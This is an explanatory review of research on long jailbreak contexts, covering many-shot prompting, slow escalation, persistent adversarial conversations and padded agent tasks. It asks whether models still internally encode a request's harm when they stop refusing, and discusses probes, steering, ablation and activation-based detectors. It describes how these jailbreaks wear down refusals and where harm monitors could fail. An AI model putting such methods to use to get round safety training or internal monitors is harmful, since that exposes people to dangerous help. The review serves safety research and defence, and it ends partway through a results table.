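# Whether language models still recognize harmful requests late in long jailbreak contexts

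## What does it mean to recognize a harmful request and still answer it?

Companies that build AI chat assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as for help with making weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. Many jailbreaks reword or disguise the request. A *long jailbreak context* instead relies on length, using many examples or many turns of conversation to get the model to answer a request it would refuse if it were sent alone.

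In Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a safety-trained model declines when a user asks how to build a bomb. It also declines when the same question, word for word, follows a handful of made-up dialogues in which an assistant readily answers other dangerous questions. But when the same question follows a very large number of such dialogues (Anthropic's researchers went up to 256), the model may answer.

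One explanation is *recognition failure*, in which the model answers because it does not register the request as harmful. After hundreds of examples, it treats a question about bombs as just another question in the series. The other explanation is *disregard*, in which the model registers the request as harmful but answers anyway. "Register" here means that something in the model's computation differs between harmful and harmless requests, and implies nothing about awareness.

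A model might answer a harmful request late in a long jailbreak because it no longer recognizes the harm, or because it recognizes the harm but fails to refuse. Counting refusals cannot distinguish these explanations, since both predict the same harmful answer, but they call for different repairs. If the model no longer recognizes the harm, developers have to restore that ability in long inputs or hand the request to a separate checker that is less exposed to the surrounding text. A monitor that reads the model's internal representation of harm would be useless in this case, because that representation would be absent. If the model still recognizes the harm, the monitor could work, and developers need to fix the link between recognizing harm and refusing.

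Some researchers are already trying to strengthen the link between recognizing harm and refusing. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) argue for safeguards that keep harm-related information influential over the response. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose extra training that ties a model's internal signals of harm and refusal together, so that a rise in either should lead to a refusal. Tying the signals together while the model reads the prompt does little if the prompt never raises the harm signal, so they also tie them together while the model writes its response.

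The two explanations can also both be partly true. A long context might weaken the model's recognition of harm without eliminating it, leaving it too weak to trigger a refusal.

### Many examples and slow escalation

A *many-shot context* is a long series of example exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, followed by the real request. It exploits in-context learning, the ability of language models to learn a pattern from examples in the input without further training.

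An *escalation context* is a conversation that moves from harmless questions to a harmful request in small steps. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that starts with the history of a war and ends with how its soldiers made an improvised weapon.

Harmful material fills a many-shot context from the start, and the final request usually states its aim openly. In an escalation context, the last message may be a short follow-up whose harmful meaning depends on earlier turns, so the model has to interpret it together with those turns to recognize the harm.

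### What happens inside the model

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *context window* is the number of tokens it can take in at once. According to Anthropic, context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, at the start of 2023 to a million or more for some models by April 2024. A *turn* is one step of a conversation, usually a user's message and the model's reply. Chat software also inserts template tokens to mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins.

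The model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of *layers*, each of which updates the vector. The vector for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update at layer $l$ for the token at position $i$, leaving out some details, as

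$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state. *Attention* (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small network, then transforms each token's state separately. The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention at position $i$ draws only on positions 1 to $i$, so a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it.

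The hidden states of a harmful request at the end of a long context can depend on everything that precedes it. The same words produce different hidden states when they stand alone than when they follow 256 dialogues. The hidden states of the earlier dialogues cannot depend on the request, because it comes after them.

The rule also explains which positions researchers read. They usually read harm at the *instruction-end position*, the last token of the user's request, because it is the first point at which the model has processed the whole request. They usually read refusal at the *response-start position*, which covers the template tokens just before the model's answer. These tokens are the same for every request, so differences between their states must come from the text before them.

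### Measuring a direction

Hidden states are too large to inspect by eye. A common way to summarize them is to find a *direction*, a vector along which some property varies. The usual recipe is the difference of means. Collect a group $A$ of inputs that have the property and a group $B$ of inputs that lack it, average the hidden states in each group at one layer and one position, and subtract:

$$d = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x).$$

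Here $h(x)$ is the hidden state for input $x$, and $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the sizes of the groups. To score a new input, project its hidden state onto the direction:

$$s(x) = \frac{h(x) \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

The dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and $\lVert d \rVert$ is the length of $d$.

Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands. At the instruction-end position, two harmful requests have states (3, 5) and (5, 5), which average (4, 5). Two harmless requests have states (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average (1, 1). The harm direction is the harmful average minus the harmless average, or (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8), so a state's harm score is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second.

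The same four requests have different states at the response-start position. The model refuses the two harmful requests, whose states are (5, 0) and (5, 2) and average (5, 1). It answers the two harmless ones, whose states are (0, 4) and (2, 4) and average (1, 4). The refusal direction is the first average minus the second, (4, −3), which also has length 5. A state's refusal score is 0.8 times its first number minus 0.6 times its second.

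In this example, a harmful request at the end of a long context has state (5, 4) at the instruction-end position and (1, 3) at the response-start position. Its harm score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, and its refusal score is 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.0.

| Invented case | Harm score | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmful request, alone | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Average harmless request, alone | 1.4 | −1.6 |
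| Harmful request after long context P | 6.2 | −1.0 |
| Harmful request after long context Q | 2.0 | −1.0 |

The request after context P scores almost as high on harm as an ordinary harmful request, but its refusal score is close to that of a request the model answers. Disregard would produce this pattern. Context Q, also invented, has state (2, 1) at the instruction-end position and the same response-start state as context P. Both of its scores are low, as they would be if the model failed to recognize the harm.

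In real data, a well-trained model refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones when they arrive on their own, so the harmful requests and the refused requests are almost the same group. Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction from harmful and harmless instructions. A direction computed this way could track harm, refusal or a blend of both. The invented example assumes that the model represents harm and refusal separately, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

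The *harm signal* is whatever in the hidden states separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The *refusal signal* is whatever separates requests the model will refuse from those it will answer. Neither signal has to be a single direction, though a direction is the simplest tool for finding either.

### Encoded, reportable, used

"The model recognizes the harm" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own kind of experiment.

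Harm is *encoded* if a probe can read it from the hidden states. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states with known labels, such as harmful and harmless, and then test on new ones. The philosophical work *Representation in large language models* (2025) connects probing to two conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state must carry information about that thing, and the system must be able to use the information. A probe tests whether the information can be extracted, but does not show that the model extracts it.

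Researchers often grade a probe by its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three harmful requests score 6, 5 and 2, and two harmless ones score 3 and 1. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it would not change if a long context lowered every score by the same amount, but an alarm whose threshold was chosen on short prompts might stop going off.

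Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, warn that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property of interest. One check is to train a second probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the model. A failed probe is also weak evidence, since the information may be present in a form that a simple classifier cannot extract.

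Harm is *reportable* if the model identifies it when asked. The usual test is *self-classification*, in which researchers ask a model to judge whether a request or conversation it is handling is harmful. This needs no access to hidden states, so it works on commercial models as well as open ones. However, a question placed after the request doesn't change the request's hidden states. The model computes its verdict at later positions, after an explicit prompt to consider harm. A correct verdict therefore shows that the model can retrieve information about the harm when prompted, but not whether that information plays any part when the model simply answers the request.

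A wrong verdict is also ambiguous, because the model may have lost the information or only failed to state it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests whether models can report changes that researchers make to their internal states. To address this ambiguity, it runs a probe alongside the model's reports. If the probe recovers nothing, the study does not count a missing report against the model.

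A model *uses* information about harm if that information causally affects its answer. Researchers can test this by changing the hidden states and observing how the model responds. *Steering* adds a direction to the hidden states. In the invented example, adding the refusal direction (4, −3) to the response-start state (1, 3) gives (5, 0) and raises the refusal score from −1.0 to 4.0. If a real model then refused, that would be evidence that the direction influences refusal. *Ablation* removes a direction by subtracting the part of the state that lies along it. Ablating the harm direction from (5, 4) leaves (1.28, −0.96), which has a harm score of zero. If a model refused a harmful request before ablation and answered it afterwards, the removed part probably contributed to the refusal.

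These tests also have limits. Barez and colleagues point out that steering can disturb several features at once, so a change in behaviour does not reveal the whole mechanism. If an ablation doesn't change behaviour, the model may still have used the information, because a second copy elsewhere in the network may have had the same effect.

Success at one grade does not guarantee success at the next. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) score the grades separately in a different setting, AI agents operating a computer. They check whether an agent opened the page with the relevant fact, whether it flags the harm when someone asks, and whether it carries out the harmful action.

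Disregard in a long context means that the model encodes the request's harmfulness, and can perhaps report it, but answers anyway. The harm signal could still shape the answer, for example by leading the model to attach a warning. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for labelling the reasoning that some models write out before answering, makes a similar distinction. It has separate labels for reasoning that acknowledges a risk but leaves it unresolved and reasoning that names the risk and overrides it in the same sentence, typically with a "but" or a "however". Such an override is about as direct a sign of disregard as text can give, though written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer. Many models answer without writing out any reasoning, so the evidence for those has to come from hidden states or from questioning the model.

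## How does refusal weaken as examples and turns accumulate?

Refusal weakens gradually in a long jailbreak context. Anthropic's researchers placed between 1 and 205 harmful examples before a harmful request and counted how often Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, answered it. With eight examples or fewer, it answered at most about 1% of requests in each of four categories. With 32 examples, it answered 18% of requests about deception and 4% of violent or hateful requests. With 205, those rates were 73% and 39%, and they were still rising.

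### The power law

The same researchers found a simple formula for the decline. They took harmful answers written in advance and measured the probability that the model assigned to them after $n$ examples:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

$P$ is the probability of the prepared answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over requests. The negative logarithm shrinks as the answer becomes more likely and reaches zero when it is certain, so a falling curve means weakening refusal. $C$ sets the curve's starting height, $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls, and $K$ is the level it approaches as the number of examples grows. A relationship of this form is called a *power law*.

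Every doubling of $n$ multiplies the term $C n^{-\alpha}$ by $2^{-\alpha}$. With the invented values $C = 16$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, the formula gives 16/√16 = 4 at 16 examples, which corresponds to a probability of $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. At 32 examples it gives 2.83, a probability of 5.9%. The next two doublings bring the probability to 13.5% and 24.3%. The formula's value falls by 29% each time, but the probability triples at the first doubling and less than doubles at the last.

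The formula doesn't give the share of requests that a model answers. A long harmful answer can be worded in many ways, and any one wording is extremely unlikely, so the measured values for Claude 2.0 on the four categories above ran into the hundreds. The advantage of the measure is that it detects changes while the model still refuses nearly every time. It shows a gradual slope where a count of answers would show no change and then a jump.

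Safety training, whether by ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, raised $C$, the start of the curve, but hardly changed $\alpha$, its slope. A harmful answer therefore became less likely at any given number of examples. In the invented case, doubling $C$ to 32 would mean that the model reached the value 4 at 64 examples instead of 16. Training on harmless replies to many-shot contexts of up to ten examples had the same limited effect.

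Anthropic also found power laws when the examples taught harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions. The researchers took this as some evidence that many-shot contexts work through ordinary in-context learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law for harmful answers on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, a power law that fits the data does not explain why the examples produce compliance. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for leaving this unexplained and proposes a drift inside the model as the cause.

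### Example counts on newer open models

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on 400 harmful requests, varying the number of examples from 0 to 256. They scored answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives a high score only to answers that comply and supply specific, relevant information. They tried each request three times and counted the highest score.

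| Examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.103 |
| 8 | 0.136 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| 32 | 0.303 | 0.176 | 0.158 |
| 64 | 0.429 | 0.212 | 0.166 |
| 128 | 0.458 | 0.259 | 0.186 |
| 256 | 0.425 | 0.286 | 0.240 |

Llama's average score more than tripled between 8 and 64 examples and then levelled off. (The paper's text says the plateau starts at 32, which fits a modified version of the model better than the original.) The scores of Alibaba's two Qwen models rose more slowly and were still rising at 256 examples. Anthropic had found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples, but in this test the larger Qwen model ended slightly below the smaller one, so size alone is a poor predictor of how a model will respond to added examples.

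The measured rate of successful jailbreaks depends on how replies are scored. Some studies search the reply for refusal phrases and count every reply without one as a successful jailbreak, even if it is rambling or off-topic. Others use a classifier to check whether the reply contains harmful content. After hundreds of harmful examples, however, a model can produce such content by repeating text from those examples, without answering the request. Orgad and colleagues chose StrongREJECT for this reason.

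### Length or harmful content?

Adding examples also adds tokens. A plain count therefore cannot separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of length.

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of context length from that of the number of examples, using Llama and Qwen models with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They packed 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples into contexts of the same length, and the attack success rate followed the length much more closely than the number of examples. When they replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, success rates stayed about as high, and in the Llama models they rose. Meaningless filler text also worked about as well on Llama. From this, they argue that models pick up a general tendency to respond, and nothing specific about harmful requests.

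An important limitation is that all these comparisons used an opening instruction that itself pushed the model to misbehave. Under a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted, though attack success rose somewhat near the maximum length. Under the adversarial instruction, success peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and recovered only near the end of the context window. The results come from 50 requests, and I would read them as evidence about how length affects a model already being pushed to misbehave.

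Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, presented the examples as earlier conversation turns and reached a different answer. They mixed harmful examples, in which the assistant helps with a harmful request, with harmless ones, in which it helps with an ordinary request. If the model learns only that "the assistant complies", the total number of examples should predict its next response. If it learns nothing new from harmless examples, only the number of harmful ones should matter. Harmless examples might also have their own effect, making the model more or less likely to comply with a harmful request.

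The tests covered four open models and 1,404 harmful requests, with two random draws of examples for each. The total number of examples was a poor predictor of compliance. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance generally rose with the share of harmful examples when the total stayed fixed. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, compliance barely changed.

To isolate the harmless examples, Dai and Patel fitted

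$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h+1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b+1),$$

where $P$ is the probability of complying, $N_h$ is the number of harmful examples and $N_b$ the number of harmless ones. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, the chance of complying divided by the chance of refusing. A negative $\beta_2$ means that harmless examples protect the model. For Gemma it was −0.20, so going from no harmless examples to 31 multiplies the odds by $32^{-0.20}$, which halves them. Llama's value was similar, at −0.18. OLMo showed no detectable effect, and GPT-OSS-20B a very small one in the opposite direction.

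The trends held when the harmless examples were rewrites of harmful requests with the same sentence structure, and when they were harmless questions on sensitive topics, so wording and topic don't explain the difference. This is about the strongest evidence of recognition that behaviour can provide, because if compliance depends on whether the earlier requests were harmful, the model must register harm in those requests. It could still fail to register harm in the final request.

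On Llama-3.1, harmless examples raised compliance in Kim and colleagues' study but lowered it in Dai and Patel's. The most obvious explanation is the adversarial instruction, but the requests also differed. Kim and colleagues kept only requests that models initially refused, whereas Llama complied with 34% of Dai and Patel's requests even without any examples. Neither study tested the other's set-up, so the cause remains unknown.

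With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the context, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, next to the request. Moving them to the start lowered compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. The examples were the same in both orders, so how much harmful examples weaken refusal depends partly on where they appear.

Models also differed in whether they copied the opening words of the example answers. When every example answer began with the same neutral label, Llama used that label in 87% of its refusals, so it had learned from the examples but still refused. Gemma almost never copied an opening phrase when it refused, but when the phrase signalled willingness to help, Gemma copied it in 52% of the answers where it complied.

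Training may account for some of these differences. An early version of OLMo, trained only to imitate good answers, complied more with harmful requests as harmless examples accumulated. The effect disappeared after *preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

### Long conversations

Unlike the invented dialogue of a many-shot context, a real conversation contains the model's own earlier replies.

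Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested much longer adversarial conversations than most studies do. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful goals, one about specialized medical advice and the other about weapon construction. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe. *Depth* counts messages from both sides after the opening request, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

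| Model | Goal | Safe replies at depth 1 | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline in refusal came early. The rates up to depth 11 cover every branch of a tree in which each side wrote two alternative messages at every step, and the process was repeated with ten random seeds. The figures for depth 101 come from 2,500 sampled conversations per model and goal.

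The user asks for harmful material at the start and then persists, so these are not escalation contexts in the strict sense. The table doesn't rank the models, because each one faced a copy of itself and some copies may be more persuasive than others. Harmful examples hardly affected GPT-OSS-20B in Dai and Patel's tests, but its safe replies fell to 28% and 38% here. The comparison is loose, with only two goals and a different classifier, but resistance to many-shot contexts evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to a persistent user.

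The share of user messages that the classifier marked safe generally rose while the assistant's share kept falling, so the simulated user does not appear to have simply become more aggressive. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions remain in the context and encourage further ones. They also warn that accumulated context may not be the only cause. A message that looks safe in isolation can pursue the harmful goal indirectly. Conversation length, user messages and previous replies also change together, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of each.

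### Agents that refuse late

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as web search. It can therefore refuse immediately or after taking some of those steps.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave agents harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, much of it random text. The effect on refusal varied by model. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens. The refusal rate of xAI's Grok 4 Fast started at about 80%. It fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to the results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle.

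Fewer refusals did not mean that models completed more harmful tasks. Grok 4 Fast's scores also fell sharply on harmless tasks, reaching zero at 200,000 tokens, so the model was failing at nearly everything at that length. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the added refusals. Filters run by the companies that host the models could have contributed too.

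A small share of refusals came only after at least one tool call. Longer padding raised that share, especially for Grok 4 Fast. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that long contexts may impair early detection of the threat, so the agent refuses only once the harm becomes clearer. That would be a temporary recognition failure. But an agent might instead recognize the harm at the outset and refuse only at the step that would cause it, since many early steps, such as a search, are harmless in themselves.

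GPT-5's steadiness under random padding is the most encouraging result for commercial models, but padding is a much weaker test than hundreds of harmful examples or a persistent user. None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026.

### Why both explanations fit

A smooth power law fits two explanations equally well. Each added example may make the final request look a little more ordinary to the model, or the harm signal may stay constant while each example strengthens the tendency to answer. The effect of order also fits both, since nearby examples could have more influence on either process.

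Anthropic's researchers added written warnings before and after a prompt with 205 harmful examples, and the share of deception requests that Claude 2.0 answered fell from 61% to 2%. The examples had clearly not destroyed its ability to refuse. Perhaps the warnings made the model recognize a harm it had been missing, or perhaps it had recognized the harm all along and the warnings made it more likely to refuse. We cannot tell which from behaviour alone. The warnings might also have made the model refuse harmless requests, which the researchers left for later work to check.

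## Does a model encode harmfulness separately from refusal?

A model can disregard harm it recognizes only if it encodes harmfulness separately from refusal. If one signal encoded both, a model whose refusal signal had faded would also have stopped recognizing the harm.

Early evidence was consistent with a single signal for both harmfulness and refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in the hidden states that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing that direction stopped a model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Other researchers often assumed that the direction also represented harmfulness, and used a request's score on it to predict whether the request was harmful.

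Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. Wollschläger et al. (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, identified several directions that influence refusal independently of one another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals, including some unrelated to safety, such as refusals of vague requests or tasks the model cannot do. The directions differed between categories, though those for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. These findings don't establish that a model encodes harmfulness separately, because all of these directions could represent only refusal.

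### Learning from a model's mistakes

To look for a harm signal separate from refusal, Zhao and colleagues studied harmful requests that models accept and harmless requests that they refuse. In all other cases, models refuse the harmful requests and accept the harmless ones, so a signal for harm can't be distinguished from a signal for refusal.

They sorted plain instructions, with no jailbreaks, into four groups: harmful requests the model refused, harmless requests it answered, harmful requests it answered, and harmless requests it refused. They used the first two groups, where the model behaved as intended, as reference clusters and tested which cluster the mistakes were closer to.

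They made the comparison at the last token of the request and at the last template token before the answer. They chose these positions because models refused harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the request were removed, which suggested that some part of refusal forms in those tokens.

One of their measures uses *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For a hidden state $h$, the score is

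$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}),$$

where each $\mu$ stands for the centre of a reference cluster. A state with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 would score 0.3, which places it on the side of the refused harmful requests. A negative score places it with the answered harmless ones.

The mistakes changed sides between the two positions:

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster just before the answer |
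|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless request, refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the request, the hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful, but just before the answer they grouped by what the model was about to do. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens and three tokens before them. The last token of the request was the only one where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model they tested.

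Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the right-hand column. The states just before the answer might still group by harmfulness, and the model might answer these particular harmful requests because, by that point, it has misjudged them as harmless. Clustering cannot rule out this explanation.

### Scores for jailbreak prompts

Zhao and colleagues also computed these scores for jailbreak prompts. They call the scores the model's "beliefs" about harmfulness and refusal, by which they mean only which cluster a hidden state falls into. The refusal scores were negative overall, as expected for prompts that the model answers. The harm scores stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak, as disregard predicts.

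Zhao and colleagues' claim that models still recognize jailbroken prompts as harmful varies in strength across versions of their work. In their conference slides, they wrote that models identify "those jailbroken prompts as harmful" and listed no exceptions, but the paper limits the finding to certain jailbreak methods. Their July 2025 abstract says these methods reduce refusal "without reversing" the model's internal belief of harmfulness, while the later conference abstract says "without suppressing". The earlier wording is safer because a belief can be suppressed without being reversed. For example, a harm score that drops from 0.4 to 0.1 has been suppressed but is still positive.

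### The reply inversion task

Steering can overcome the limits of clustering, but ordinary steering could not show that the models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. When Zhao and colleagues added the harm direction to the hidden states of harmless requests, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refused them. Adding the refusal direction had the same effect, so the supposed harm direction might have been another refusal direction.

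The two vectors point in very different directions, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. This is only weak evidence that they have separate functions, because Wollschläger et al. showed that directions at right angles need not be independent when researchers intervene on them.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing call for opposite words. They presented the request as something a user wants to do, then appended a question asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, although models normally begin with "Certainly" when they help and "No" when they refuse.

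Zhao and colleagues illustrate the task with a harmless and a harmful request:

| Request | Without steering | After changing the harm signal | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harm direction changed the model's answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful. The same direction makes a model refuse in ordinary use, but here it produced a word of agreement, so it cannot simply be pushing the model towards words of refusal. It seems to change the model's judgment of harm, which then leads to whichever word the task requires.

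Adding the refusal direction changed the answer about the bomb from a correct "Certainly" to "No", which in this task means that making a bomb could not cause harm. A direction that represented harmfulness should have left "Certainly" in place. The cake example is less informative on its own because the answer stayed at "No", which could mean that the direction had no effect on this kind of question.

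This result also answers much of the concern about clustering. In this task, the direction found at the response-start position had the opposite effect from the harm direction. If that position encoded a mistaken judgment of harm, the two directions should have had similar effects.

### Is "No" a refusal?

A reader of Zhao and colleagues' forum summary of the paper objected to how they counted refusals. In the ordinary steering test, they counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry", and in the inversion task, if the answer was "No". The reader argued that a model that answers "No" to a question about harm has answered the question rather than refused to. On this view, the refusal direction failed to produce a refusal in the inversion task, which undermines the claim that it controls refusal at all.

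One of the paper's authors largely accepted the distinction. The author replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, and that this effect may be shallow, in that the direction may directly bring out words that models learned to use when refusing. The author considered it an open question whether models also represent the broader idea of declining to answer. The author expected that, without the instruction to choose between two words, some replies would ignore the question and decline, while others would amount to "No".

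The objection doesn't weaken the case for a separate harm direction, because that case rests on the switch to "Certainly". But it does mean that a low refusal score mainly suggests that the model won't open with the usual words of refusal. The score is weaker evidence that the model will comply, because a reply that starts by complying can still turn into a refusal a few sentences later.

### A detector built from the harm signal

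Zhao and colleagues also turned the harm signal into a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request as harmful or harmless by the cluster its hidden state falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, an earlier version of Meta's safety classifier. The test set included prompts that had jailbroken the models through persuasion, prompt templates or adversarial suffixes (strings of odd-looking text added to the end of a request). It also included harmful requests that the models answered without a jailbreak and harmless ones that they refused, so a detector could not do well by calling everything harmful.

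Latent Guard did about as well as Llama Guard 3 or better. The gap was widest for persuasion prompts. On Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Qwen2 had answered these harmful prompts, even though its hidden state still lay on the harmful side for about three quarters of them. The remaining quarter may be recognition failures or errors by Latent Guard, which is a very simple detector.

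Zhao and colleagues then tested the signal against harmful fine-tuning, which retrains a model to accept harmful instructions. In the paper's abstract, they report that the retraining had "minimal impact" on the internal belief of harmfulness, and on the project page they describe the signal as largely unchanged. In their forum post, they also call the signal robust to this retraining, but in the next sentence they write that the retrained model still views harmful instructions "as harmless", which must be a slip for "harmful".

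So a model can stop refusing harmful requests and still encode that they are harmful. But a harm signal that persists after fine-tuning may not persist in a jailbreak context, because fine-tuning changes the model, while a jailbreak context changes only the text before the request.

The harm signal also varies more than a single direction suggests. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions differed across risk categories, while refusal directions were more consistent. A detector built from requests about weapons might therefore miss some requests about fraud. It might also react to superficial features. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the instruction's last token explained the harm scores in 71 of 75 pretraining runs.

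### Recognition without refusal

Chua and colleagues also found a similar separation between harmfulness and refusal across five model families, with the two directions furthest apart in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious version of the claim. It describes a "recognition axis" for knowing that a request is harmful and an "execution axis" for refusing it, and tests Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

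Instead of reading harm and refusal at different positions, they separated them by switching parts of the model off. Attention in each layer runs through several parallel units called *heads*. Wu and colleagues used an existing algorithm to find the heads most responsible for refusal, then recorded hidden states with those heads on and off. The recognition axis separates harmful from harmless requests while the heads are off:

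$$\Delta_{\text{recognition}} = h_{\text{harmful, off}} - h_{\text{harmless, off}}.$$

The execution axis captures what the heads add to harmful requests in particular:

$$\Delta_{\text{execution}} = (h_{\text{harmful, on}} - h_{\text{harmful, off}}) - (h_{\text{harmless, on}} - h_{\text{harmless, off}}).$$

Switching heads off also disturbs the hidden states of harmless requests, for reasons unrelated to refusal. The second bracket measures and removes this disturbance. This works only if the chosen heads carry all of the refusal signal and none of the harm signal. If some refusal signal remains when the heads are off, it ends up in the recognition axis.

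In the early layers the two axes pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9. In the deep layers they were roughly as similar as two random vectors. Wu and colleagues interpret this as the structural gap that jailbreaks exploit. However, almost any two unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular, so a poorly estimated axis would give the same result.

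Their interventions are more informative. In one, with the refusal heads already off, they strengthened recognition in harmful requests by multiplying the recognition vector by factors from 1 to 20. The output became more explicit and toxic, but the refusal rate stayed at 0% at every factor. A strong harm signal therefore does not lead to refusal without those heads, but that doesn't mean an intact model would register the same signal and still answer.

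In another test, Wu and colleagues left the heads on and wrote 100 ambiguous prompts, half of them requests for a piece of writing and half requests for instructions. One was a request for an effective way to silence someone, to which Llama normally responded by suggesting a calm, firm tone. When they added the recognition axis, Qwen interpreted 96 of the 100 prompts as harmful and refused 90 of them. Mistral interpreted 74 as harmful and refused 69. Llama interpreted 42 as harmful but refused only 4, usually writing something dark with a warning attached instead.

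In two of the three models, stronger recognition almost always led to refusal. Llama is the exception, but the prompts may explain part of its result, since a model doesn't have to refuse to write a grim story.

The reverse intervention, subtracting an axis from the hidden states while the model handles a harmful request, shows the same split. These are the shares of requests from JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, that drew a harmful answer:

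| Model | No change | Recognition axis subtracted | Execution axis subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
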